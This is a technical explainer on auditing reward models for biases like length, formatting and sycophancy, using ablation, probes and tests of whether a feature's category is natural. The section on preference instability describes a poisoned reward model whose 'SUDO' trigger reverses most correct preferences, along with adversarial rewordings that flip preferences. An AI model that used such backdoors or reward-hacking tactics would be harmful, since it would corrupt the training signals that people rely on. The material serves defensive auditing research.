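| Assertive decisiveness | "Should" replaces "can" |
| Credibility through quantified uncertainty | Adds a confidence level of 80–90% |

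These are all recognisable ways to make an answer sound more expert or thorough, as expected from a method that has to describe each behaviour in words. For a longer list of 15 general preferences, the researchers also had GPT-5.5 discard patterns specific to a task or topic. This filter would remove an exception for recipes.

The researchers then added the suspect behaviours to rejected answers and trained the reward models further on these altered examples, mixed with ordinary preference data. RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to such behaviours, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Further training on ordinary preference data alone raised it to 76.2%, so about 70% of the improvement did not require knowing the mechanisms. For the other two reward models, the share was about 60%.

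### Changing the activations

To remove a direction from the activations, an auditor subtracts whatever part of the activation vector h lies along it. If p is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the result is

h′ = h − (p · h)p.

This procedure is called ablation. In steering, the auditor instead adds a chosen amount c of the direction p, giving h′ = h + cp, and runs the rest of the network to see how the score changes.

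A change in the score shows that the later layers respond to that direction. It doesn't show that the direction's label is correct, or that its usual variation affects the score much. Suppose a latent varies between 4 and 6 in real answers and adds 0.1 points to the score per unit. Suppose also that a later part of the network subtracts 3 points whenever the latent falls below 2, which never happens with real text. Setting a latent of 5 to zero then lowers the score by 3.5 points, although the latent never accounts for a difference of more than 0.2 points between real answers.

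Setting the latent to a typical value avoids this problem. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares setting it to zero, the median, and the value from the other answer in the pair. The median worked best on reward-model benchmarks.

Replacing the original activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction introduces error. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this error by applying autoencoders trained on the base model Llama 3.1 to a reward model built from it. In the lowest ten layers, reconstruction changed the score by 0.65 to 1.14 points even with no latents removed. The error was much larger and more erratic in higher layers. An auditor should therefore compare the score after ablating a latent with the score after plain reconstruction, or subtract only the latent's contribution from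 the original activations.

If the score doesn't change, the reward may still depend on the property. A duplicate latent may carry the same information, as described earlier, or the auditor may have removed the wrong direction. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), for example, trained an autoencoder with one latent for each of several attributes, such as length and confidence, and compared two directions for reducing a reward model's dependence on an attribute. Using the latent's decoder direction improved accuracy on three tests of bias by about half a point each. Using the direction in which activations varied with the latent across real answers improved it by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points.

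An auditor who had tried only the decoder direction might have concluded that the reward barely depended on these attributes. But the direction based on real answers also captures whatever tends to accompany the attribute. If longer answers in the data are also more accurate, removing the length direction also removes some of the reward's sensitivity to accuracy.

### Removal as a test

Removing a shortcut should raise a reward model's accuracy on pairs of answers where the shortcut favours the worse answer, lower it where the shortcut favours the better one, and leave it unchanged where the shortcut favours neither. RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, includes all three kinds of pairs. In its Hard pairs the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, in its Easy pairs the right answer does, and in its Normal pairs the styles match.

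Sun and colleagues remove latents, and Shinoda and colleagues fix neurons at their median values. Liu and colleagues edit the reward head. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) remove directions from the activations just before the head, a method they call mechanistic reward shaping.

| Study | Reward models | Biases | Main effect | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
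| Sun and colleagues | Six built on Llama 3.1, one on Gemma 2 | Markdown formatting, politeness | Hard pairs: +7.3 points on the Llama models | Normal pairs: −1.0 point |
| Shinoda and colleagues | Two, with 2 and 7 billion parameters | Length, paragraphs, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks, bold text | Hard pairs: +1.9 and −0.8 points | RewardBench: +0.2 and +0.1 points |
| Liu and colleagues | Five, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters | Seven, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy | Hard pairs: +8.3 points | A fixed limit on the loss for held-out preference data |
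| Fein and colleagues | Five, including three from one developer | Length, expressions of uncertainty, position of the answer | Average correlation of reward with length: from 0.10 to 0.04 | RewardBench 2: from 70.1% to between 69.3% and 70.1% |

#### Latents for formatting

To find latents for formatting, Sun and colleagues generated 500 pairs of answers with the same wording, one in Markdown and one in plain text. They chose the ten latents that responded most strongly and consistently to the difference, out of 131,072 in each of ten layers, and set them to zero.

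As expected, accuracy on the Llama models rose by 7.3 points on Hard pairs, fell by 5.1 on Easy pairs and changed little on Normal pairs. But the average gap between Easy and Hard pairs shrank only from about 42 points to about 30. The other latents, or other differences in style, must account for the remaining 70% of the gap.

The researchers also tried subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain activations, without an autoencoder. Average accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%, close to chance. They concluded that formatting and quality are too entangled to separate without a sparse autoencoder. Accuracy may instead have fallen because this method subtracts the same amount from every answer, even one with no Markdown, and so pushes plain answers outside their usual range. For two of the models, accuracy rose to about 81% on Hard pairs and fell to about 20% on Easy ones,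 which suggests that the edit reversed the preference for formatting instead of removing it.

The same latents can also matter in different ways to related reward models. When the researchers chose latents using one model and removed them from another, Tulu, its accuracy on Hard pairs rose from 33.9% to 62.3%. But its accuracy on Normal pairs fell from 73.8% to 63.4%, so Tulu probably used those latents for more than a preference for formatting.

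#### Neurons that correlate with a bias

Shinoda and colleagues used simple code to measure five properties, such as the number of exclamation marks. They found the neurons whose activations correlated most strongly with each property and fixed about 21,500 neurons in the smaller model and 1,900 in the larger one.

The effects were small. In the main example, the larger model preferred a false explanation of autumn leaves to a true one by 0.016 points before the edit, and preferred the true one by 0.063 points afterwards. Its accuracy on Hard pairs fell slightly overall. When it labelled new preference data, it chose the longer answer 63.2% of the time before the edit and 63.4% afterwards.

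That model's scores do depend on length, or on something closely tied to it. Subtracting 0.001 points per character raised its accuracy on Hard pairs by nearly 10 points. Correlation does not prove influence inside the network any more than it does in the text, so the neurons that correlate with length may not be the ones through which length affects the score. The researchers suggest that fixing too few neurons may also explain the weak result.

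#### Edits to the last layer

The methods of Fein and colleagues and Liu and colleagues look different but have the same form. If the reward head has weights w, the score is w · h plus a constant. Removing a fraction α of the direction p from h gives

w · (h − α(p · h)p) = (w − α(w · p)p) · h.

Changing the activations just before the head therefore has the same effect as changing the head's weights. Liu and colleagues use the expression on the right, with their own choice of direction and strength. No layers follow the head, so this edit avoids the problem of later layers responding to unusual activations.

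Removing the probe's direction can still remove too much. Suppose the reward weights are w = (2, 1), and making an answer more accurate moves h along (1, 0), so one unit of accuracy adds 2 points. A probe for length gives the direction p = (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with accuracy because the longer examples were also more accurate. Then w · p = 2, and fully removing p from the weights leaves (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The score no longer depends on the probe's direction, but a unit of accuracy now adds only 0.8 points.

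Fein and colleagues limited this overlap by building each probe from examples that differed mainly in one way. For uncertainty, they compared "The answer is" with a version that began by admitting doubt. For length, they compared short and long correct answers to the same school maths problem. Each probe was the average activation for one group minus the average for the other.

Adding an expression of doubt to the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. Removing the direction for doubt reduced this drop in all five models. Afterwards, each model scored direct answers higher on questions it had ranked correctly and hedged answers higher on questions it had got wrong. This is good evidence that the edit removed a crude penalty on doubt and left a more useful signal in place.

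An older reward model was biased towards long answers, while several newer ones were biased against them so strongly that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. Removing the length direction helped in both cases. When the models were used to pick the best of 64 maths answers, it also slightly raised the share of correct picks, from 62.1% to 62.8%. General accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by at most 0.8 points, although the researchers' formal test would have accepted any loss of less than 5 points.

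The result depends heavily on the strength of the edit, α. Setting α = 1 removes everything along the direction, while α = 1.5 brings back half of the original amount with the opposite sign. In a test of whether reward models favoured high stated confidence only for correct answers, one model's correlation between confidence and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at α = 1, but fell to 0.01 at α = 1.5. Two other models did best at α = 0.5, probably because their response to stated confidence was already partly justified.

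#### Tests that reward overcorrection

Liu and colleagues report the largest gains, but their benchmarks can't distinguish a fair judge from one with the opposite bias. One benchmark consists of 1,000 pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer and the longer one had at least as much Markdown. The edited models' average accuracy on it rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, but a judge that always chose the shorter answer would get 100%. Hard pairs on their own have the same weakness. One length correction that Shinoda and colleagues tested raised accuracy on Hard pairs from 50% to 80% but lowered it on Easy pairs from 88% to 60%.

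Better evidence comes from language models that Liu and colleagues trained with the original and edited versions of RM-Mistral-7B. When trained with the edited version, one model averaged 285 words per answer instead of 331, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated its answers 4.53 out of 10 for quality instead of 4.29. A second model also wrote shorter answers, with almost no change in quality. Claude rated both models as less sycophantic. The edits therefore seem to have removed some real biases without making the answers worse.

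### Biases that resist removal

Fein and colleagues class length, uncertainty and position as biases that a simple linear edit can reduce. They list sycophancy and a preference for the style of particular language models among those that resist such an edit.

One sycophancy test used only questions that a reward model answered correctly without help, then added a suggestion from the user. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models agreed with it 24% to 63% of the time. A linear edit could not reduce this agreement without also reducing agreement with correct suggestions or causing other losses.

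A natural category, "agrees with the user", could explain this result more simply than an unnatural one. Its direction may be perfectly linear. Removing it reduces good and bad agreement alike, because both involve agreeing with the user and they differ in whether the user is right.

A probe based on averages can also miss a category that depends on two properties together. Let a be 1 if the answer agrees with the user and −1 if it doesn't, and let u be 1 if the user is right and −1 if not. On a yes-or-no question, the answer is correct when a and u match.

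- The correct combinations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which average (0, 0).
- The incorrect combinations are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which also average (0, 0).

The difference between the averages is zero, so this kind of probe finds no direction, even though correctness is about as natural and important as any category a reward model could learn. A later layer might also combine a and u into a single direction for correctness, so a linear edit that fails to remove the category at one layer can work at a later one.

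The bias towards particular styles is harder to classify. For each of ten language models, Fein and colleagues calculated how likely the model was to write a given answer, compared with the typical likelihood under the others. The size of the correlation between this relative likelihood and reward averaged only about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. "Sounds like Qwen" has no ordinary definition, but answers in that style may share vocabulary, sentence structure and layout. If so, the category is natural by the standard of prediction, even though it is hard to describe.

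An unnatural category may also be easy to remove. In a reward model with a linear head, the category "answers that score above 5" corresponds to a single direction, w, and removing w gives every answer the same score. Yet that category could contain accurate answers, inaccurate recipes and anything else the model has learned to favour.

The number of directions is also an unreliable guide to whether a category is natural. Fein and colleagues report that some smaller or differently trained models represent one bias along several directions. They also use a method that repeatedly finds a direction for a property and removes it. Removing a mixture of unrelated exceptions might take many rounds, but so might removing a natural category such as apologies, which can be formal, casual, sarcastic or in another language. If a property resists a linear edit, therefore, the edit was too simple or removed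 something useful. This is at most weak evidence that the category is unnatural.

### When separation is possible in theory

Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, assume that two groups of hidden variables generate the text, spurious ones and ones that reflect the intended preferences. They prove that, under their assumptions about this process, one can identify the intended group from the data. The proof holds whether or not there is a measurable stand-in for the spurious variables, such as a word count.

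Proofs of this kind generally assume that different combinations of hidden variables produce different texts, since otherwise the variables could not be inferred from the text. They also assume enough variation in the data, since no method can separate two properties that always occur together.

Even a successful separation would not rule out every unnatural category. In the earlier example, the reward model favours accurate answers but makes exceptions for recipes and letters of complaint. If topic is a spurious variable, a reward model trained only on the intended variables can't learn those exceptions. But topic sometimes matters for good reasons, as when a question about poisons calls for more caution. Topic is then an intended variable, so a reward model that uses only intended variables could still learn the wrong rule for recipes.

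## Testing whether the feature's category is natural

A feature can affect the reward whether or not its category is natural. For example, if an auditor removed either a penalty on web addresses or an arbitrary exception for inaccurate recipes, the scores would change. Five tests help tell such cases apart, though a natural category can fail any of them for unrelated reasons.

### Describing the category and checking fresh cases

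Suppose a latent is active on 200 answers in a sample. The auditor reads them and sorts them into 90 that thank the user, 70 that end in an exclamation mark and 40 that list films. The description "gives thanks" covers 45% of the answers, while "gives thanks, ends in an exclamation mark or lists films" covers all of them. But the auditor reached full coverage only by adding parts until no answers were left over, and a description with enough parts can cover any 200 answers.

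The auditor then tests the three-part description on 100 fresh answers on which the latent is active, and it covers only 62. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so chance can't explain the fall from 100%. The auditor had fitted the description to the first sample, and the category also contains other kinds of answers.

For this test to be fair, the auditor has to set the fresh answers aside before reading any, draw them from the latent's whole range of activation strengths, and fix the description in advance. The auditor also needs to know what share of answers fit the description when the latent is inactive. If that share is 20%, 62% is about three times as high, and the description captures a real part of the category. If it is 60%, the description is almost useless.

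A three-part description can also pass. If it covered 98 of the 100 fresh answers and few others, the auditor would know almost exactly when the latent is active. The category would still be unnatural, because thank-yous and lists of films have so little in common that the auditor would learn almost nothing else about an answer from knowing it belongs. So the number of unrelated parts matters as well as the coverage.

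Coverage may be low only because the auditor described the category badly. The 38 uncovered answers might end with "Hope this helps" or "Good luck with the move". The description "ends on a friendly note" would then cover them, as well as the thank-yous and most of the exclamation marks, but the lists of films would still need an explanation. The auditor needs to test the new description on a fresh sample, having used the last one to write it. If the category is natural, a few rounds should produce a short description that keeps fitting new samples, whereas the description of an arbitrary mixture will probably gain another part each round.

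Some natural categories have no everyday name. A chemist might recognise what a group of answers has in common when it looks random to everyone else, so an auditor should show the examples to specialists before giving up on describing the category.

### Rewording the answers

An auditor can also reword the 200 answers and count how many still activate the latent. Suppose 84 of the 90 thank-yous do, and 39 of the 40 lists of films, but only 12 of the 70 answers that ended in an exclamation mark, because the rewording usually removed the mark. The latent would seem to respond to the idea of thanks in one group and to punctuation in another, which suggests that its category is a mixture.

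#### What makes a preference unstable

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* applies this idea to whole preferences. It defines a change as meaning-preserving if both answers keep their substance and people would still prefer the same one. A reward model is unstable on a pair of answers if it scores the right answer higher before such a change and the wrong one higher afterwards.

The researchers tested two recent Skywork models, a safety-trained model called Beaver-7B, and a model that other researchers had deliberately corrupted. They used 2,312 harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF, and pairs of true and false answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. For each model, they took the pairs it had ranked correctly and changed them in three ways.

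- **Paraphrases.** They used gradients to find the five tokens in each answer that most affected the gap in scores. GPT-4o rewrote the text at those points, and the process repeated up to 15 times or until the preference reversed.
- **Added phrases.** They added a warning to the better answer, such as "Warning: This response may be harmful or misleading", and an endorsement to the worse one. They tried up to five pairs of phrases.
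- **A trigger word.** They inserted "SUDO" into the prompt. The corrupted model had learned to respond to this word from training data in which 10% of the examples were poisoned.

The table shows how often the first two methods reversed a correct preference.

| Reward model | Paraphrases, HH-RLHF | Phrases, HH-RLHF | Paraphrases, TruthfulQA | Phrases, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, built on Llama | 41.0% | 36.0% | 63.1% | 85.0% |
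| Skywork, built on Qwen | 37.8% | 33.1% | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| Beaver-7B | 53.2% | 76.0% | 60.0% | 99.4% |
| Corrupted model | 30.7% | 26.6% | 27.7% | 23.9% |

The trigger word reversed 92.5% of the corrupted model's correct preferences on HH-RLHF and 96.9% on TruthfulQA.

These figures don't show how often ordinary rewording reverses a preference, because the researchers searched for changes that would reverse it. Some preferences may also have been very weak. The Skywork model built on Llama ranked only 28.4% of the TruthfulQA pairs correctly before any changes, so it may have ranked many of those correctly by only a small margin.

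Some of the changes may not preserve people's preferences either. In one published example, a sympathetic reply about drinking becomes "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to for unwinding", which a reader might reasonably like less. Readers might also rate an answer lower if it warns that it is misleading.

#### Finding the latents that shift

The study also defines instability for individual latents. For each pair, it takes the absolute difference between a latent's average strength in the better answer and in the worse one. If a paraphrase changes these strengths from 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.2, the difference falls from 0.7 to 0.1, a shift of 0.6. A latent is unstable if the absolute value of its average shift over many pairs exceeds a chosen threshold.

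This definition misses some large changes. Shifts of 0.6 in half the pairs and −0.6 in the other half average to zero, so the latent counts as stable. If a latent's strengths on the two answers swap from 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.9, the size of the difference stays at 0.7 even though the latent is now stronger on the other answer. An auditor should also record the change in the latent's strength on each answer.

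To test whether unstable preferences can be detected from the latents, the researchers trained an autoencoder with 16,384 latents on layer 12 of each model. They then trained a small neural network to distinguish changed pairs from the originals, using either the latents or the raw activations. The table shows its accuracy for the Skywork model built on Llama, on HH-RLHF. Random guessing would be about 50% accurate.

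| Type of change | Raw activations | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases by GPT-4o | 50.9% | 94.6% |
| Paraphrases by Claude, absent from training | 53.5% | 72.5% |
| Original phrases | 68.9% | 93.9% |
| New phrases, absent from training | 54.9% | 83.1% |

The latents are clearly better for detection, but accuracy fell by 22 points when Claude wrote the paraphrases. The detector had probably learned to recognise GPT-4o's style as well as unstable preferences. Comparing reversed pairs against GPT-4o paraphrases that left the preference unchanged would help separate the two.

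The large gap between latents and raw activations is surprising, because the encoder computes every latent from the raw activations. The gap may exist because the researchers averaged over the tokens of each answer. If two tokens have activations of 1 and −1 along some direction, the raw average is zero, but a latent that responds only to positive values averages 0.5. The encoder ran before the averaging, so the latents may have kept information that the raw averages lost.

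A latent that shifts after rewording may have nothing to do with the reversed preference. To test this, the researchers suppressed the 200 latents in the corrupted model that had risen most after each kind of change, and compared the result with suppressing 200 random latents. Suppressing the chosen latents restored 95.1% of the preferences reversed by the trigger word, against 14.1% for random latents. For the added phrases, the figures were 50.4% and 27.0%. For paraphrases, they were 35.4% and 34.8%, so suppressing the chosen latents worked hardly better than suppressing random ones.

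#### Instability without unnaturalness

A category's stability under rewording does not determine whether it is natural. "Written in a formal style" is a natural category, but rewording its members in a casual style will remove most of them. The invented rule that favours accurate answers, except in recipes and letters of complaint, is unnatural but would survive almost any rewording, since a reworded recipe is still a recipe.

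Rewording therefore gives evidence against naturalness mainly when the reworded answers fall outside the category but keep every property that seemed to put them in it. Even then, the latent may have been barely active before, so that a tiny change switched it off. The auditor should compare how strongly the latent activates before and after rewording, and use more than one language model for the rewording.

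### Looking for the category in other reward models

Other networks trained on the same preferences are more likely to learn a category if it reflects real structure in the answers than if it arose by accident in one training run. In the earlier example with 8 unrated kinds of answer, if five reward models each judged inaccurate recipes at random, all five would agree only one time in 16.

To apply this test, an auditor trains several reward models with different seeds, and preferably on different base models, and gives them the same answers. Two autoencoders can learn different latents even from the same network, so the auditor shouldn't expect latents to match across models. A safer approach is to look in each model for any direction that separates the same answers, and to check whether the same edits change the score in the same way.

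#### Different seeds

The 25 reward models in *Helping or Herding?* agreed on familiar comparisons and diverged elsewhere. To make them, the researchers pretrained five versions of T5, an older Google language model, with different seeds, then trained each version five separate times on the same feedback.

The researchers then trained language models to summarise posts, using one reward model at a time, and had the other reward models rank the summaries. Agreement between the reward models fell during training, especially between those with different pretraining seeds and when the penalty for drifting from the starting model was weak. Each language model had learned to write summaries that its own reward model scored highly. Answers on which reward models start to disagree are therefore a good place to look for accidental categories.

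The reward models shared other mistakes. Only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the dialogue data contained a list. About half of the language model's answers contained one after training against three of the five reward models, or against the average of all five. Training for summary quality roughly doubled the length of summaries, and training for factual accuracy made them shorter and removed many of the numbers.

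Lists, length and numbers are all natural properties, and nobody wanted the reward models to favour them to this extent. Recurrence is therefore evidence that a category is natural, but not that it is the intended one. Recurrence also limits the value of averaging several reward models, because averaging can't remove a shortcut they share. Averaging did still help when five models had different pretraining seeds. Summaries produced using their average won 90% of comparisons with the original language model's summaries, against 85.3% for a typical single reward model.

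#### Different base models

A category may also recur because the reward models were built on the same base model. Christian and colleagues, who found the contrast between "Love" and "Freedom", extended it to ten open reward models and 54 prompts. Models built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher, and words about individual achievement lower, than models built on Llama did. When the prompts asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. This suggests that the models were responding to what the words mean rather than giving some words a high score whatever the prompt.

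The same differences were present before any reward training. To measure them, the researchers treated the difference between two language models as a reward. If p is the probability that Gemma gives a word and q is the probability that Llama gives it, the word's score is

½(p + q) × (log q − log p).

A positive score means that Llama gives the word a higher probability than Gemma does. If Gemma gives "Love" a probability of 0.4 and Llama gives it 0.1, the score is 0.25 × log 0.25 ≈ −0.35. The weight ½(p + q) prevents meaningless tokens from dominating the results. If Gemma gives a token a probability of 10⁻⁹ and Llama gives it 10⁻¹², the logarithms differ by 6.9, but the score is only about −3.5 × 10⁻⁹.

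The researchers compared 21 pairs of Gemma and Llama models, and "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all of them. The gap generally grew with model size. An auditor can use this method to trace where a candidate came from by checking whether the base model already had the preference.

Another group built one reward model on each base, and the two still differed strikingly in this way after training on more than 630,000 preferences. The training also preserved each base model's ability to generate text, which may have helped the original preference persist.

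These results make both outcomes of the test harder to interpret. Love and freedom are natural themes, so a natural category can fail to recur on another base model. If a strange category recurs in five models built on Llama, the models may all have inherited it from the same pretraining run. Recurrence across different base models is much better evidence that a category is natural than recurrence across seeds is.

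Networks may also represent the same task differently for no important reason. *Individual differences among deep neural network models* describes image classifiers that differed only in their random initial weights. One group had accuracies between 84.4% and 85.9%, but the distances between activations for the same images differed from network to network, especially in the deeper layers. Rotating the activation space leaves these distances unchanged, so the differences can't be explained just by the same pattern appearing on different neurons. Failure to find a matching direction in another network is therefore weak evidence against a category being natural, unless the networks also score its members differently.

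### Checking the category's shape

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed that natural concepts correspond to convex regions in a space where distance represents dissimilarity. A region is convex if every point on a straight line between any two members is also a member. Any shade between two shades of red, for example, should also be red. *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (2024) gives two of his reasons: experimental evidence about how people divide up colours, and the ease of learning convex regions.

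Combining categories with "and" preserves convexity, because the overlap of two convex regions is convex, but combining them with "or" usually doesn't. The three-part description of thanks, exclamation marks and films would therefore be a typical failure of convexity, since ordinary answers would lie between its parts.

In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) developed two ways to measure convexity in a network. For Euclidean convexity, they took pairs of examples that the network assigned to the same class, picked ten evenly spaced points on the line between their activations, and ran each point through the remaining layers. The score is the share of these points that the network assigned to the same class as the pair.

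Points on a straight line may not correspond to any real input, so they also measured convexity on a graph. They linked each example to its ten nearest neighbours and found the shortest path between two members of a class. The pair's score is the share of intermediate examples on that path that belong to the class. It is 1 if the two members are direct neighbours and 0 if no path connects them. The final score is the average over many pairs.

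For the invented latent, suppose the three groups lie far apart, every path within a group stays inside it, and every path between groups passes only through other answers. The 200 answers form 19,900 pairs. Of these, 4,005 are within the thank-yous, 2,415 within the exclamations and 780 within the lists of films, so the score is 7,200/19,900 ≈ 0.36. If the thank-yous and exclamations instead form one region of friendly endings, 13,500 pairs have paths that stay inside and the score rises to 0.68. The lists of films would still form a separate group.

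Random labels provide a baseline for the graph score. Tětková and colleagues found that they scored roughly one divided by the number of classes. If the latent is active on 200 of 2,000 answers, 200 answers chosen at random would score about 0.1, so even 0.36 shows some structure.

The scores in real networks were well above these baselines for images, sounds, text, human movement and blood cells. Across classes, convexity before further training correlated weakly with the share of each class that the network later recognised (0.22 on the graph measure and 0.24 on the Euclidean one), accounting for only about 5% of the variation. A later study, *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (2024), compares graph convexity with an odd-one-out test. An auditor could use a similar test by asking people to pick the non-member from a set of answers.

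Some categories pass the Euclidean version automatically. The basic kind of latent described earlier is active when w · h + b is greater than zero, where w holds its encoder weights. For a point that is a fraction t of the way from h₁ to h₂, the value is

(1 − t)(w · h₁ + b) + t(w · h₂ + b),

which is positive whenever both members' values are. Every such latent therefore has a perfectly convex category in its own layer, however arbitrary the answers look. The same applies to "scores above 5" just before a linear reward head. Tětková and colleagues proved a similar result for the last layer of a classifier, where graph convexity could still be considerably lower than 1. An auditor should use the graph measure, and preferably take the distances from a different model.

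A natural category can also have a low score. "Uncomfortable temperatures" is easy to understand and useful, but comfortable temperatures lie between the hot and cold ones. Apologies in English and Japanese may form two distant groups because the network also represents language. With too few examples, the graph may break into pieces, so that pairs that more data would connect score zero. Repeating the measurement with twice as many answers should reveal this last problem.

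### Checking what a probe could have learned anyway

If an auditor trains a linear probe to recognise a proposed category in a small study, high accuracy on the training answers is almost no evidence that the category is real. With 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can perfectly fit any labelling of up to 4,097 answers, provided that their activations are in general position (no unlucky alignments).

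#### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed comparing a probe's accuracy with its accuracy on an arbitrary task. Their main example involved parts of speech. For the control, they gave every distinct word a random label and kept that label wherever the word occurred. "Walk" might always be an adjective and "green" always a verb. They defined

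selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

If a probe scores 97% on real parts of speech and 92% on randomly assigned ones, its selectivity is only 5 points, so it could have reached most of its accuracy by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy. They also found that probes on a layer of ELMo, an early language model, were about as accurate as probes on a random representation but much more selective.

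*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds the same kind of control for parts of speech in African languages. For a reward model, an auditor could give each prompt a random label and apply it to all the answers to that prompt. If a probe learns these labels nearly as well as the proposed category, its success on the category is weak evidence that the category is natural. The control should have as many members as the proposed category and use the same answers, or the comparison won't be fair.

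Control tasks have their own weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a simple lookup table can solve them by remembering each word's label and guessing the most common label for new words. If 5% of the words in a test are new and the table guesses wrong on 80% of those, its accuracy is 1 − 0.05 × 0.8 = 96%. Such a task mostly measures how easily a probe can tell familiar words apart.

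That ability depends on the network as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task fell substantially when a random model replaced the trained language model. The trained model evidently made individual words easier to identify. Low selectivity may therefore come from activations rich enough to make both natural and arbitrary categories easy to read, rather than from a fault in the proposed category.

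The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the network encodes the property, which is reasonable if the control is good. But a length detector that happens to fit the labels for apologies would also have high selectivity. Holding out whole topics is a better check. A probe for a natural category should still work on unseen topics, even though random labels for those topics can't be guessed.

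#### Combinations of unrelated properties

A network may contain directions that accurately track categories nobody would call natural. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested that if a language model linearly represents two properties, it will tend to represent their "exclusive or" (XOR) as well, which is the property of having exactly one of the two, such as "apologises or mentions fruit, but not both". In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024), Sam Marks reported experiments that supported Shah's suggestion, even for pairs of properties with no obvious reason to be combined. Marks had thought the suggestion very unlikely and had set out to disprove it.

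This is surprising because a linear probe can't compute XOR from the two original directions alone, as in the earlier example of agreeing with a user who may be right or wrong. The network has to add another direction.

With 1,000 basic properties, there are 499,500 pairs and about 2^1000 combinations of any number of them. No network could give each combination its own direction. The XORs may be side effects of other computations. A comment on Sam Marks's post suggests that neurons computing one property also help compute others, so the strength of the apology signal might depend slightly on whether the answer mentions fruit. That dependence would be enough for a probe to recover the XOR.

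A reward model may contain hundreds of thousands of such directions, almost all with no effect on the reward. An odd combination of properties is a serious candidate only if changing them together moves the reward by more than the effects of changing each one separately would predict.

Probes can also fail in a new way, by learning the XOR of two features. Let a be 1 if an answer apologises and −1 if it doesn't, and define b the same way for mentioning fruit. The XOR is then −ab. If none of the training examples mentions fruit, b is always −1 and the XOR equals a, so the probe can use either one.

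- A probe that computes 0.7a − 0.3ab gives exactly a on the training examples. On answers that mention fruit it gives 0.4a, which has the right sign but a smaller margin.
- A probe that computes 0.4a − 0.6ab also gives exactly a in training. On answers that mention fruit it gives −0.2a, so it gets every one of them wrong.

Sam Marks considered whether basic properties cause more variation in the activations than their XORs do. Training a probe would then mostly favour the direction for the basic property, which could explain why probes often generalise well. An auditor can check by including answers both with and without any property that might matter. But nobody can list every such property, so a probe's failure on a new topic may come from the probe even when the network's own category is natural.

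#### Probes without labels

Some probes are trained without human labels. Contrast-consistent search, for example, tries to find what a language model treats as true. It presents the model with each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and looks for a probe that assigns the two versions probabilities that add up to 1, with one close to 0 and the other close to 1. A probe for truth would meet both conditions because exactly one of the two answers is correct.

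Many other probes satisfy them. With eight questions, a probe can favour either "yes" or "no" on each, which gives 2⁸ = 256 perfect solutions. One matches the truth, another is its exact opposite, and a third might favour "yes" whenever the question mentions fruit and "no" otherwise. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues argued in 2023 that such methods can find arbitrary properties of the text instead of knowledge.

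Requiring the probe to be linear rules out some of the 256 solutions, but it rules out fewer if the network linearly represents many arbitrary XORs. The fruit probe computes the XOR (or its opposite) of whether the question mentions fruit and whether the answer is "yes". Truth has the same form in this setup, because it depends on whether the answer given matches the correct one. In a network that linearly represents many such XORs, requiring linearity isn't enough to identify the right solution.

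An auditor should treat an unsupervised probe as a source of candidates, because an odd category it finds may come from the probe's objective rather than the reward model. Rerunning the probe with different seeds and with an irrelevant word added to half of the questions would show how easily its result changes.

### When the results conflict

Counting passes and failures is a poor way to combine the tests, because some bear more directly than others on the definition of an unnatural category. The direct tests are whether a description works on fresh cases and whether it predicts properties the auditor chose in advance. The tests of rewording, recurrence and shape give indirect evidence, and a probe control mainly shows whether the probe can be trusted. The table shows the most likely interpretation of some common conflicts between tests.

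| Results | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| No description works, but the category recurs on different base models | A natural category without a familiar name | Show examples to specialists and measure the chosen properties |
| A short description works, but the category doesn't recur | A natural category that depends on the base model | Look for the same preference in the base model |
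| A short description works, but rewording removes most members | A natural category based on wording | Edit the wording alone and measure the score |
| A long list of unrelated parts works on fresh cases | A stable but unnatural mixture | Test whether each part affects the reward |
| A probe works, but no edit or ablation moves the score | A property that the reward doesn't use | Drop the candidate |

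A failed test is stronger evidence that a category is unnatural when natural categories rarely fail the same test. Suppose 10% of the candidates are unnatural, and a test fails 80% of unnatural categories and 20% of natural ones. A failure raises the odds that a candidate is unnatural from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%. Failing a second test with the same error rates raises the odds to 16:9, or 64%, if the two tests are independent.

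The tests often aren't independent. If an auditor lacks the right word for a category, the description will fail, and a rewording test that relies on the same description may fail too. The second failure then adds little evidence, and the probability stays close to 31%. Checking whether the feature recurs on another base model is more useful in this case, because the result doesn't depend on the auditor's vocabulary.

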